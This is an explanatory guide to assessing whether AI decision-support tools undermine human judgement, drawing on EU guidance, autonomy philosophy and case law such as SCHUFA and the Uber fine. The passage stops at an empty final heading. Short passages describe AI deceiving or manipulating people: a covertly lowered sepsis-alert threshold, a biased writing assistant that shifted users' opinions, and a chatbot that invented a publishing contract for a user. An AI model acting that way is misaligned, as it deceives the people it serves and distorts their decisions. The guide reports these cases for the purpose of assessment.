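# Assessing whether AI systems interfere with human decision-making

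## The question assessors ask about AI and human judgement

Many public bodies, hospitals and companies use AI systems to score, rank or recommend, but leave the final decision to a person. Assessing such a system for interference means finding out whether that person still uses their own judgement to decide.

A hypothetical benefits officer opens a claim for housing support, and her screen flags it as a high fraud risk before she has read it. She then finds that two months of payslips are missing from the file. On another day she might have put this down to a change of job, but today it looks like concealment, and she refuses the claim. Nobody told her to refuse it, and the software could not refuse it itself. The flag may have drawn her attention to a real problem, or she may have stopped weighing the evidence once she saw the flag. The refusal letter would read the same in either case,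 and the officer herself may not know which happened.

Benefits offices are a natural place to worry about AI interfering with human judgement. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, FRA (2025), names decisions on public benefits and asylum as areas where AI systems can affect fundamental rights especially deeply. But AI can also interfere with decisions people make for themselves, such as when a shopper picks from a ranked list or a patient consults a symptom checker.

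### The wording and where it came from

The central question on this subject comes from a checklist, *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)*, which the High-Level Expert Group on AI published on 17 July 2020. The group asks organisations whether their system could affect autonomy by "interfering with the end-user's decision-making process" in some other "unintended and undesirable" way. The end-user is the person who uses the output, here the officer. The group then asks whether the organisation has any procedure to keep the system from inadvertently affecting autonomy.

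The European Commission had set up the group in June 2018. The first draft of the group's ethics guidelines drew more than 500 comments, and the group presented the final text on 8 April 2019, according to the Commission's page on the *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019). The guidelines set out seven requirements for trustworthy AI, starting with "human agency and oversight", and include an early version of the assessment list. The Commission tested that version with more than 350 stakeholders from 26 June to 1 December 2019, using an online survey, in-depth interviews and a discussion forum, according to its *Pilot the Assessment List of the Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*.

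The High-Level Expert Group on AI explains on the website of the online version, *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, that after the pilot it shortened the list, removed overlaps and used fewer adjectives that were open to interpretation. The final question on interference still depends on the word "undesirable", which is very open to interpretation.

The group wrote separate questions for several related concerns. The table paraphrases these questions and applies each to the benefits office. The group uses "subject" to mean a person the system affects, such as the claimant.

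| Concern | What the expert group asks | In the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Confusion | Could end-users or subjects be unsure whether advice or a decision comes from an algorithm, or whether they are dealing with a human? | The claimant believes that an officer picked out her file by hand |
| Over-reliance | Could end-users come to rely on the system too much? | The officer refuses flagged claims without checking the payslips |
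| Other interference | Could the system disturb the end-user's decision-making in some other way that nobody intended or wants? | The officer checks everything, but reads the file as a search for fraud |
| Attachment, addiction, manipulation | Could the system create attachment, stimulate addictive behaviour or manipulate its users? | Hardly arises; it matters more for a companion chatbot or a shopping app |
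| De-skilling | Could the workforce lose skills? | After two years officers struggle to spot a forged payslip unaided |

The item on interference comes immediately after the one on over-reliance and uses the word "other", so the group evidently regards over-reliance as one way of interfering with a decision and wants the later item to cover the rest. An AI system can interfere with a decision even when nobody over-relies on it. For example, an officer might override the flag and approve the claim, but only after spending an hour looking for signs of fraud that she would never have looked for otherwise. She then has less time for the next claimant, and her picture of this one has changed. An assessor who counts only the cases in which officers follow the flag will miss this kind of interference.

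"Unintended" is harder to defend as a boundary. A shop may rank its own products first on purpose, or a ranking algorithm trained on past clicks may arrive at the same order without anybody planning it, and the shopper sees the same page either way. Interference is therefore better defined as a change in how a person decides that bypasses or weakens their own judgement, whether or not anyone intended it. The definition still needs some form of "undesirable", because useful tools are meant to change decisions. A doctor who reconsiders a diagnosis after a well-founded alert has been helped. Where help ends depends on what autonomy means. Philosophers disagree about that, but a serviceable starting point is the capacity to decide for oneself, for reasons one understands and accepts as one's own.

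The expert group's glossary doesn't define autonomy, interference or over-reliance, and the list sets no threshold and prescribes no test, so an organisation can answer "no" in good faith without having looked. The list is a self-assessment tool with no legal force, and organisations may use whichever elements they find relevant. Research has not filled the gap since. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, finds no consensus definition of autonomy for interactions between people and AI, little access for outside researchers to data on how people use these systems, and few studies that follow users over time.

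European law addresses part of the question. *Article 14* of the EU AI Act covers high-risk systems, the Act's category for uses that can seriously harm health, safety or fundamental rights. The people who oversee such a system must be able to remain aware that they may tend to over-rely on its output, and to "disregard, override or reverse" that output. These requirements concern what an overseer knows and can do. The benefits officer could meet both, with training and an override button, and still read the missing payslips as she did.

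### The basic terms

A decision support system produces an output, such as a score, flag, ranking or recommendation, for use in a decision that a person formally makes. A recommender system is a type of decision support system that selects and orders items for someone to choose from, such as products, videos or job candidates. The expert group puts recommender systems, predictive policing and financial risk analysis in the same category because they all guide or influence people's decisions.

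Under the group's definition, end-users can be consumers or professionals. When the end-user is a professional, the subject is usually someone else, who may never see the system or learn that it exists. The shopper is both end-user and subject. This difference affects what an assessor can find out. An agency's files record both the flag and the decision, but nobody records what a shopper would have bought if the list had been in a different order.

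Three phrases describe where people stand in relation to a system:

- *Human in the loop* means that a person can intervene in every decision cycle. The officer who handles each claim is in the loop. The expert group remarks that in many cases this is neither possible nor desirable.
- *Human on the loop* means that people can intervene while the system is being designed and can monitor it in operation. A supervisor who reviews each month's flags is doing the monitoring part.
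- *Human in command* means that someone oversees the system's activity as a whole, its social and legal effects included, and can decide when and how to use it, or not to use it at all. In a benefits agency this would be the director.

These are all capabilities, so an officer who could intervene in every claim but never does is still, by definition, in the loop. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, addresses this problem in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). It argues that if people accept an output mainly because a machine produced it, the process is in effect automated, and it calls this "quasi-automation", a term borrowed from the researcher Wagner. Many descriptions of such tools say that "a human makes the final decision". An assessor can learn from this who signs off on the decision, but not how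 that person reached it.

Automation bias is the tendency to give a machine's output more weight than the evidence warrants. It also includes missing what the machine fails to flag. For example, an officer who studies flagged claims closely may skim the rest. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* traces the bias to people overlooking signs of error or believing the machine to be better than they are. Automation bias can lead to over-reliance, which means following an output when one's own judgement or the available evidence would have been better. People can also over-rely for other reasons, such as having to review forty claims in a morning.

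The override rate is the share of cases in which a person's decision departs from the system's output. In its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), the EDPS suggests override frequency as one indicator of whether an organisation takes oversight seriously. A very low rate is ambiguous on its own, because officers may be deferring to the tool or the tool may almost never be wrong. A high rate is not reassuring either, because the EDPS also points out that a system that needs frequent correction to work properly is unfit for use until someone repairs it.

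### Where judgement can be lost

Human judgement can be lost in a single decision, in a person's skill over time, and in an organisation's rules. An assessor has to check each one separately, because evidence that reveals a loss in one may not reveal a loss in another.

**In the single decision**, the loss starts before the end-user sees anything. A decision-support system has already selected the data and drawn inferences from them. Its output, which the EDPS describes as coming at the end of a series of intermediate steps, then frames the options for the person reading it. People anchor on the first suggestion they see and favour information that fits what they already believe, so it matters that the officer saw the flag before the file. In a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants, cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, people corrected fewer of an AI system's wrong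 suggestions when correcting them took extra work.

An assessor wants to know how the officer would have decided without the flag. The assessor can't tell this from a single file, because the officer can't read it for the first time both with and without the flag. The assessor has to compare officers who see the flag with officers who don't, or compare the officer's view before the flag appears with her view after.

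**Skill** declines more slowly, so comparing cases from a single week won't detect the loss. The best-known worry is that people get worse at judgements they stop practising. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, the 2026 safety report cites a study in which clinicians' rate of detecting tumours during colonoscopy was 6% lower after several months of performing the procedure with AI assistance. This is one study of one visual task, so the figure can't be applied to benefits claims, but it suggests that at least some skills can decline within months.

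The expert group asks about de-skilling under its sixth requirement, on societal and environmental well-being, separately from the items on autonomy, so an assessor who stops after the autonomy items will miss it. The two are connected because an officer who has forgotten how to read a payslip has little basis for rejecting a wrong flag, even if she is free to do so. The tool's output may hide this loss of skill while the tool is running, so the EDPS recommends periodically testing staff without it. These tests take away some of the convenience that leads people to hand work to a machine.

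Judgement can be lost **in the organisation's rules** even when every individual remains able to exercise it. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment services used an algorithm to sort jobseekers into three categories, which determined how much support they got. Advisers had the authority to override the category. But the EDPS reports that they had excessive workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to override, and that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. An adviser who was given the same tool in a laboratory might have overridden it sensibly. In the employment offices, the output had come close to a de facto rule, meaning an output that is officially advisory but settles nearly all cases.

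A company's interests can influence how its staff respond to AI recommendations even if no manager forbids anything. The EDPS describes experiments by the Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending, who received recommendations from either an AI system built to reduce bias or one without that feature. They were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness even when those interests were only implicit. Warning such professionals about automation bias would probably change little, because deference to the AI system was at most part of the reason for their decisions.

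This last kind of loss mostly concerns officials and professionals, since a shopper, for example, has no manager. The other two can happen to anyone who makes decisions with a machine's help.

### The order of work

An algorithmic impact assessment is a structured examination of how a system may affect people, carried out before and during its use. The result determines the duties that follow, which may include changing the system, adding safeguards or not using it.

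The expert group recommends that its list be completed by a mixed team of designers, data scientists, lawyers, procurement officers, managers and the front-line staff who will work with the system. The front-line staff are the most needed for questions about interference, because they know the order in which the screens appear and what happened to colleagues who overrode a score.

The work itself falls into this order:

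1. **Set a standard.** Decide what would count as interference in this particular decision and what would count as help, before looking at any data.
2. **Decide whether to assess.** The label "advisory" does not settle the matter.
3. **Choose a form of assessment.** The available instruments differ in what they cover and in what they oblige an organisation to do.
4. **Trace the output.** Follow it from the screen to the decision: who sees it, at what moment, and what they do next.
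5. **Measure reliance.** Find out how often end-users follow the output, and above all how often they follow it when it is wrong.
6. **Look for de facto rules.** Compare what the policy allows with what happens in nearly all cases.
7. **Choose safeguards.** Match each one to the place where judgement is being lost, and test whether it works.

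## Telling interference from legitimate help

If we define interference as a change that bypasses or weakens a person's own judgement, where help ends depends on what counts as bypassing or weakening it. Philosophers have offered at least four answers, and they disagree even about ordinary cases.

A hypothetical doctor on a hospital ward gets an alert that a patient is at high risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The patient looks fairly well to her, but she knows the alert is usually right, so she orders antibiotics. The patient does turn out to have sepsis. The doctor never learns why the alert appeared. It isn't obvious whether she made a good decision with help or stopped deciding.

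### What guidelines mean by autonomy

Official guidance on AI tells assessors to protect autonomy, but it is less helpful than it should be because the guidelines use the word in different ways. *Human autonomy in the age of artificial intelligence* (Prunkl, 2022) compares several of them. The High-Level Expert Group takes protecting autonomy to mean avoiding "unjustified coercion, deception, or manipulation". The OECD refers to a "capacity for human determination". Other documents call for control over autonomous systems, or for the protection of human decision-making power. The Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body for computer scientists, doesn't define the word in its code of ethics.

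Prunkl sorts these uses under two headings, authenticity and agency. Authenticity means that the beliefs, values and reasons behind a choice are the person's own, not the product of manipulation or distortion. Agency means that the person can act on them, which requires meaningful options. If a feed slowly reshapes a shopper's taste, she loses some authenticity but keeps all her options. A claimant loses agency when a housing office wrongly refuses him support, even though he knows what he wants.

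Agency and authenticity should be kept apart because they need different safeguards. Prunkl points out that protecting people from online manipulation takes quite different measures from ensuring that a passenger has authority over a driverless car. An organisation that treats autonomy as one thing can therefore assume that a safeguard for agency also protects authenticity. For example, an override button does not help a doctor if an alert has already changed her view of the patient, and a full explanation of the alert is of little use if her hospital forbids her to depart from it.

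### Endorsement on reflection

Some philosophers judge an influence by what the person affected would think of it. A smoker, for example, may want a cigarette and also want not to want it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003), Harry Frankfurt held that people act freely when they are moved by desires that they wholeheartedly want to be moved by. Frankfurt was writing about freedom of the will, but writers on autonomy adopted the idea. Gerald Dworkin (1981), in *The Concept of Autonomy*, argued that people are autonomous only when they identify with the influences that motivate them, and that the process of identifying must itself meet certain conditions. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy, ethical* lists manipulation, coercion and unacceptable social conditioning among the things that would undermine this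 process. In John Christman's version, as Prunkl summarises it, a decision is authentic if the person would not feel alienated from it after reflecting critically. Christman also considers how the person came to have the desire.

The doctor passes this test easily. If a colleague asked her the next day whether she was glad she had relied on the alert, she would say yes. She can endorse relying on it without understanding how it works, much as she relies on a laboratory's blood results.

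These accounts are called procedural because they concern how people come to accept a desire and place no limits on its content. Their weakness is that an influence may also have shaped the reflection used to judge it. Critics cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argue that a manipulated person's considered judgements can be as tainted as her ordinary desires, and that testing those judgements by further reflection starts an infinite regress. A benefits officer who has spent two years treating flagged files as fraud may reflect carefully and see nothing wrong with the habit. Defenders reply that the reflection must be free of distorting influences. This is reasonable, but someone still has to say which influences distort.

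Dworkin later dropped the explicit requirement that people identify with their desires, partly because people have many traits that are their own but that they don't approve of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* describes the revised view as requiring, among other things, the capacity to ask whether one identifies with one's desires. This requirement is easier to meet, but a doctor with thirty patients and an alert every ten minutes may still not meet it.

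Prunkl argues that observing what users do can't establish whether a system manipulates them. Assessors therefore have to test whether users endorse their decisions when given a chance to reflect critically. Because of the regress problem, this test will be more informative if users first learn how the tool has affected their decisions.

### Hidden influence

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. An influence is covert if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily discover it by trying to work out what was affecting them. Persuasion is open, since it offers reasons the person can weigh. Coercion is open too, since people usually know when someone is taking their options away.

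On one view, a nutrition label is harmless because it helps people slow down and think, while placing healthy food at eye level in a cafeteria is plausibly manipulative, though it might still be justified. Manipulation, on this view, always does some harm to the process of deciding, even when it steers people towards their own goals. A good outcome can outweigh that harm but doesn't remove it. So a supplier accused of manipulating doctors can't answer the charge simply by showing that its alerts are accurate.

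Nobody has manipulated the doctor in the example. The alert appeared in plain view, and she knows it influenced her, although she doesn't know the reasons behind it. If the supplier also sold the antibiotic and had quietly lowered the alert's threshold to increase sales, that would be manipulation. It would exploit her trust in the alert, even if this patient needed the drug.

The main limitation of this account is that it requires intention, but interference can be unintentional. An assessor can avoid this problem by looking for hidden influences, whether or not anyone intended them.

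Klenk and Hancock (2019), in *Autonomy and online manipulation*, object that someone can be manipulated and remain autonomous. They imagine Cordula, who uses an app that prompts her to question social expectations. She stops seeing several old friends, trains for a triathlon and, on reflection, endorses these changes. Klenk and Hancock think she still seems manipulated. The example isn't very convincing, because the app appears to work openly and Susser and colleagues could deny that it manipulates her. But Klenk and Hancock also conclude that a loss of autonomy has to be shown by empirical testing, and an assessor should accept that conclusion even if they reject the example.

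### Competence and values within a skill

A doctor can lose autonomy in diagnosis while keeping it fully in the rest of her life. *Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) studies autonomy within a single domain of skill. It divides this autonomy into competence, the ability to make informed judgements in the domain, and authenticity, the ability to form values there that are really one's own.

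Part of competence is knowing when to stop trusting a tool. A radiologist can see that a patient has failed to hold their breath during an MRI scan, and knows that the image will be poor. AI systems usually give no comparable sign. Even a confidence rating can mislead, because a tiny change to the input can produce a badly wrong output with high confidence. The doctor therefore has only the alert's general record to go on, and she can't tell from it whether this patient is one of the exceptions. She would have ordered the same antibiotics if the alert had been wrong, so by this standard her competence has suffered, even though she did the right thing.

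The values in question can be specific, such as how many unnecessary courses of antibiotics are worth giving to avoid missing one case of sepsis. A doctor's view on this may and should change over time. Buijsman and colleagues ask only that she be able to become aware of the change, because otherwise she can't judge whether it fits her deeper commitments. They cite an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues in which people wrote posts about whether social media is good for society, using a writing assistant biased towards one side. Their posts and the opinions they gave afterwards tended to follow the assistant's bias. Only 10% noticed the bias when it matched their existing view, and 30% when it contradicted it. The experiment is good evidence that people miss such influences, but much weaker evidence that a doctor's standards drift over years of alerts, which Buijsman and colleagues put forward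 as a hypothesis.

They also accept that some losses are harmless. A programmer who writes worse code unaided may have nothing to regret if she writes better code with an assistant. They consider losing control over decisions and values much more serious, though they don't argue for this at length. An assessor has to decide which losses matter in each job by asking which skills people will still need when the tool flags nothing. On the ward, one of these is recognising sepsis in a patient who has triggered no alert.

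### Power over the choice

The accounts so far mainly concern what goes on in the doctor's mind, but relational accounts also include how other people treat her. Laitinen and Sahlgren (2021), in *AI Systems and Respect for Human Autonomy*, hold that autonomy consists partly of respect from others. On this view, a doctor with every relevant skill could still lack full autonomy if her hospital doesn't treat her as capable of judging.

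Accounts of domination focus on power. In republican political thought, people are unfree if someone else holds arbitrary power over them, even if that person never uses it. *Digital Domination* (2025) applies this idea to AI and notes that early feminists such as Mary Wollstonecraft had already extended it from the power of rulers to the power of men over women. *Beneficent Intelligence* (2023) defines domination more exactly, as having enough power over another person's information or circumstances to secure the choice one wants, whatever that person values. Assistance, by contrast, supports a person's ability to choose because the choice matters to their own idea of a good life.

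On this view, nobody can judge the doctor's case without knowing what would have happened if she had ignored the alert. NarxCare, for example, is an AI system that predicts whether a patient asking for opioids might be addicted. Buijsman and colleagues, drawing on research by Pozzi, report that doctors who prescribe more than NarxCare advises are labelled overprescribers and may lose their licence or be prosecuted. A doctor facing these penalties may follow a score she can see is wrong. An assessor should count that as interference too, because her judgement no longer affects what she does, even though it has not, strictly speaking, been bypassed or weakened.

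Concern about domination can also be a reason to give end-users less discretion. *Digital Domination* reports Sparks and Jayaram's argument that government by algorithm may protect people from domination better than human rule does, though they accept it could also make things worse. The argument has some force, because a claimant whose housing depends on an officer's mood is also in someone's power. A fixed rule might leave him freer, provided he can contest it.

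### Where the verdicts part

The table changes one fact at a time about the doctor and applies each account.

| The doctor's situation | Endorsement on reflection | Hidden influence | Competence and values | Power over the choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She knows the alert's record and is free to ignore it, but can't tell when it is likely to fail | Help | Help | Some loss of competence | Help |
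| The supplier has secretly lowered the threshold to sell antibiotics | Interference, if she would object on finding out | Interference | Interference, because she has no way to notice | Interference, if the supplier can in effect settle what she prescribes |
| The hospital reports doctors who ignore alerts, though she would have followed this one anyway | Probably help | No manipulation, because the threat is open | Interference from outside pressure | Interference |
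| After years of alerts she treats at a lower level of risk than she once thought right, and hasn't noticed | Help for Frankfurt; Christman would ask how the change came about | No manipulation, because nobody intended it | Interference | No domination, because nobody controls the change |

An assessor would miss the hospital's threat by looking only for hidden influence, and the slow change in the doctor's standards by looking only at power.

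### Deferring to a better judge

One could argue that the doctor was autonomous all along because she chose to defer to something more accurate than herself, as people do with pilots and lawyers every day. Joseph Raz, in *The Problem of Authority*, asks how subjecting one's will to someone else's could be justified. *The Service Conception* sets out his conditions, two of which matter here. Following the authority must help the person act better on the reasons that already apply to her than she otherwise would, and getting the matter right must be more important than deciding it for herself.

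The condition about doing better can be illustrated with invented numbers for the alert. Suppose the alert is right about 90 patients in 100, and the doctor alone is right about 85. If she always follows the alert, she gets 90 right. If she overruled it only on four of its ten mistakes, she would get 94. But if she also overruled six correct outputs, she would get 88, which is worse for her patients than always deferring. So a doctor who can't tell good alerts from bad ones may be right to follow them all. The complaint is then less about her than about the designers, who gave her no sign of when the alert might be wrong. Even if the alert is right about 90 patients in 100 overall, it may be right much less often for some groups, such as patients who have just had surgery, and deferring may not be justified for them.

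The condition about deciding for oneself matters more for people making choices about their own lives than for professionals making decisions for others. Susser and colleagues quote the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who wants to choose the furniture for his own apartment even though a decorator might do it better, and feels more strongly still about choosing his career. Diagnosing sepsis is different, because the patient wants the right treatment and doesn't mind whose idea it was.

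The reply also assumes that the doctor chose to defer. *Safeguarding Autonomy* (Subías-Beltrán, Pujol and de Lecuona, 2025) describes two kinds of over-reliance that involve no such decision. In forced over-reliance, people have to use a system or face exclusion. In passive over-reliance, they drift into it through overconfidence or weariness. Subías-Beltrán and colleagues want people to be able to decide when to give up autonomy and in what form.

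Even a real choice to defer may not permanently settle whether the help is legitimate. Some philosophers, including Marina Oshana, deny that people who freely place themselves under someone else's control remain autonomous afterwards. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records the objection that this view reserves autonomy for ways of life the theorist approves of. Walsh (2023), in *Substantive or Procedural Autonomy*, suggests that deference and autonomy are easier to reconcile if autonomy is something people exercise over time. If so, the doctor must remain able to reverse her choice, and she won't be able to if, after five years of alerts, she can no longer recognise sepsis without them.

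### The professional's loss and the subject's

Another objection is that the doctor has lost nothing that belonged to her, because doctors, judges and caseworkers have discretion so that patients, defendants and claimants get better decisions. If the alert detects more sepsis than she does, she has no more reason to complain than a surgeon whose hospital makes her count the swabs. A shopper is different because her taste is her own and she needn't justify it to anyone.

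This is mostly right, and it means an assessor shouldn't spend much time on injured professional pride. But the objection holds only while the tool serves the subject well. When it doesn't, the subject may depend on the professional's discretion. NarxCare screens a patient's whole history of buying medication, which can include painkillers for a pet. The patient can explain this to a doctor, but the system doesn't process the explanation, and a doctor who fears for her licence has a reason not to act on it. This also wrongs the doctor to some degree, because she has to answer for a decision she didn't make freely.

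Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, argues that debates about human oversight have paid too little attention to the person being judged. Ji accepts that research on automation bias and over-reliance has identified a real failure, but says it usually focuses on the operator, such as the judge, physician or caseworker who uses the system. Ji thinks it matters at least as much whether the person being judged can still understand, question and reshape the judgement. An assessor might find that a doctor examined every alert carefully, but that a patient who would have refused intensive treatment never learned that a score had prompted it.

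Some of the subject's loss happens before the operator sees anything. When an institution measures need by predicted cost, or merit by a score, it has already narrowed what the subject can ask for. Ji adds that rights to contest a result usually apply after the goal has been fixed, for example once the only remaining question is how to qualify for a loan. Ji uses "illusion of opting" to describe situations where people appear to make a major choice while losing the capacity to form and question their own aims. One example is a security guard in Guangdong whose chatbot produced praise for his poems, then a fictitious publishing contract with a 100,000-yuan advance, and finally directions to a meeting that never took place. He was both end-user and subject, so there was no separate operator to oversee.

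Ji focuses mainly on choices that shape a whole life and says little about how to examine a routine benefits claim. An assessor needs evidence about the operator as well as the claimant, because a caseworker who is willing to listen may be the claimant's only practical way to question a score.

### Four questions for any system

The weight each question deserves depends on who is deciding. For people who decide for themselves, endorsement and hidden influence matter most, because they are entitled to make their own choices, even bad ones. When the end-user is a professional, it matters more whether she can spot errors and act on what she finds, because the subject bears the consequences if she can't.

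1. Would end-users still accept the tool's influence if they knew how it had affected their decisions? This rests on the procedural accounts of Frankfurt, Dworkin and Christman. It helps to show people some of their own past cases before asking, and to ask when no manager is listening.
2. Does the tool influence people in any way that they couldn't easily notice, and who benefits? This comes from Susser and colleagues, without their requirement that somebody intended it.
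3. Can end-users tell when an output is likely to be wrong, and would they notice if their own standards had changed? This is the test of competence and authenticity in Buijsman and colleagues. A doctor who can describe the last alert she distrusted, and why, is a good sign.
4. What happens to an end-user who departs from the output, and what can the subject do to question it? The part about the end-user rests on the accounts of domination, and the part about the subject on Ji. An assessor should ask to speak to the last person who overrode the tool, and to someone who was on the receiving end of a decision.

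## Deciding whether an advisory tool needs assessment

Organisations often say, sometimes correctly, that a tool "only advises" and therefore falls outside the rules on automated decisions. But different laws apply different tests to this claim, so a tool can fall outside one law and still be covered by another.

Suppose a logistics company gets 400 applications for a depot manager position. It has bought a tool that scores each CV from 0 to 100 for fit with the job and ranks the applicants by score. According to the supplier's brochure, the recruiter always makes the final decision. She can open any application, move people up or down the list, or ignore it. She has time to read about 40 applications, so she reads the top 40. She invites eight people to interview and presses a button that sends everyone else a rejection.

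### Decisions by a machine alone

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's general data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The law firm Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026) explains that the only exceptions rest on a contract, a legal basis or the person's consent. An organisation relying on an exception must still provide safeguards. Under two of the three exceptions, these include a chance to contest the decision with a human being. UK law has been more permissive since 2025, but it also requires safeguards.

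Losing the chance of a job is probably significant enough, since the GDPR's preamble gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example. The dispute is therefore about whether the decision was "solely" automated. The supplier can point out that a human pressed the button, which is a good answer for the 40 applicants whose files the recruiter read. But the recruiter rejected the other 360 based only on their scores, without opening their applications.

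The tool is best understood as having advised on the 40 applications the recruiter read and decided the other 360. She chose to read 40 applications rather than 100, but that was a decision about her workload and involved no judgement about any particular applicant. An assessor should therefore ask whether the tool makes decisions separately for each group of subjects, because the answer here differs between groups.

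### When the score is the decision

In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it (case C-634/21). The case concerned SCHUFA, a German agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and supplies the scores to lenders. Before the ruling, SCHUFA could use a common argument for avoiding Article 22, that it decided nothing because the bank chose whether to lend. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score almost always led to refusal.

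The Court worried that counting only the bank's refusal as a decision would leave a gap in protection. The agency would not have to explain its scoring, and the bank usually couldn't because it didn't know how the score was produced.

This ruling makes Article 22 more likely to apply to the ranking tool. If the recruiter almost never interviews anyone who scored below 70, the score itself may count as the decision, even for applications she reads, and both the supplier and the employer may have duties under that article. The Court did not specify what percentage of decisions must follow a score before they count as drawing "strongly" on it. The ruling also concerned a score that one company passed to another, so it is less clear how it applies to an employer that builds and runs its own tool.

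### What the Uber fine settles

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over automated decisions about its drivers. *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, published by the board of Europe's data protection authorities (EDPB), summarises the decision. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and concerned incidents between 2018 and 2022. Uber's systems temporarily deactivated accounts over suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently deactivated them when ratings stayed low. Drivers earned nothing through Uber while their accounts were inactive. The authority also found that Uber had told drivers too little about the automation.

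Uber disputes part of this. According to the Euronext news report *Exclusive Dutch regulator fines Uber 966 million automating driver suspensions*, the company says that it never automated permanent deactivations and that it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. It also says that fraud suspensions were usually brief and that it made them permanent only after human review. Uber has appealed, and no court has given a final ruling.

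The fine doesn't establish how much human review is enough, because the authority found none to evaluate. The French regulator, the CNIL, worked on the case with the Dutch authority, and its *Automated decisions* (2026) describes the ground for the fine as a "complete absence of human intervention". Mondaq's *A New Sanction Against Uber Based On Automated Decision-Making* is more useful for borderline cases, because it reports that the Dutch authority expects any human review to be effective and capable of changing the outcome. The recruiter's button doesn't meet that standard for the 360 applicants, since she knew nothing about them that could have changed her mind.

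The timing of a review matters too. Even if Uber did review fraud cases before closing accounts for good, the driver had lost income by then. Similarly, the logistics company can't defend rejecting applications unread by showing how carefully it interviewed the eight people who got through.

### The AI Act's exemption

The AI Act starts from what a tool is for. An annex to the Act lists uses that count as high-risk, and one of them is recruitment, including filtering applications and evaluating candidates. Article 6(3) then exempts systems that pose no significant risk of harm, including because they don't materially influence the outcome of a decision. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May 2026, explain how the Commission reads this exemption. A system must meet at least one of four conditions, shown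 here with examples from the draft:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as checking a lawyer's bar membership against the official register.
- It improves the result of work that a human has already completed, such as by flagging contradictions in a finished document.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, as in an audit of anonymised hiring records, and doesn't replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper human review.
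- It performs a preparatory task, such as sorting degrees into standard categories without giving them any weight.

The ranking tool meets none of them. The European Commission says that scoring or ranking material relevant to a decision goes beyond a narrow procedural task. It also says that a tool can count as preparatory if it supplies general information, but not if it evaluates the specific case or makes a recommendation on it, because it then plays a "decisive role". In any event, the exemption is never available for a listed system that profiles people. Profiling means using personal data to evaluate things about people, such as their likely performance at work, which is the ranking tool's whole purpose.

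The supplier's statement that the recruiter always decides doesn't change this result. According to the draft, human involvement doesn't affect whether a tool's purpose falls within the high-risk list. The type and degree of involvement can help show that the tool's task is merely procedural, preparatory or an improvement on finished work, but requiring a human to take part isn't enough to obtain the exemption. In one of the draft's examples, recruiters may review, override or supplement the recommendations of a matching and ranking tool. The Commission still classifies the tool as high-risk because its scores and rankings are a primary input to the decision.

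The European Commission judges a tool's intended purpose by its instructions, sales materials and technical documents taken together. A line in the terms of service that excludes recruitment would therefore carry little weight if the brochure showed a recruiter using the tool to choose whom to interview.

A supplier also can't avoid assessment by dividing the tool into parts. For example, one module might extract qualifications from CVs, another compare them with the job description, and a third sort the results. The first might be exempt on its own, but the draft treats all three as a single system if their combined purpose or joint outputs materially influence decisions about individuals. It applies the same principle to AI agents that work together. A module can keep its exemption only if it is genuinely separable and its output doesn't feed into the assessment of individual cases, as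 with a program that only books interview slots.

Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reported on 20 November 2026 that the consultation on the guidelines had closed in July but the Commission had not adopted a final version. Even the final version won't be binding, because only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The draft is the best available guide for now, and an assessor has time to revisit the classification because the obligations for the listed uses don't apply until December 2027.

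The draft could also exempt some tools that influence decisions. In one of its examples, a tool that shows an official the legal provisions and internal guidelines relevant to a benefits decision could count as preparatory because it doesn't evaluate the case. But an official who sees the guidance on fraud and not the guidance on hardship may well reach a different decision. Another exempt example is a tool that organises CVs in a searchable database. If recruiters only open the first page of search results, the order of those results could matter as much as an explicit ranking.

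People get less protection from this part of the Act when they make the decision themselves. A tool that ranks vacancies for a job-seeker, and shows the results only to her, falls outside the recruitment category in the draft. The Commission excludes it because she controls its use and the employer doesn't. The tool could still hide a suitable job from her or steer her towards worse ones, so it may deserve an assessment even though its legal classification doesn't require one.

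### Canada's wider test

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which binds federal departments, covers systems that make or support an administrative decision, including tools that only advise. It applies without proof that officials draw strongly on the output or that the output materially influences the result. If a department used the ranking tool to sift applicants, the directive would cover the tool even if a recruiter read all 400 applications. It would not apply to the logistics company, because that is a private business.

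Such a wide test also catches tools that hardly matter. Canada deals with this by making later duties depend on the expected impact. This is the better approach for an assessor who is free to choose a threshold, because it is much easier to establish that a tool supports a decision than how strongly. The European tests are more useful afterwards, for working out which legal duties apply and which parts of the process look most worrying.

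### The facts to collect

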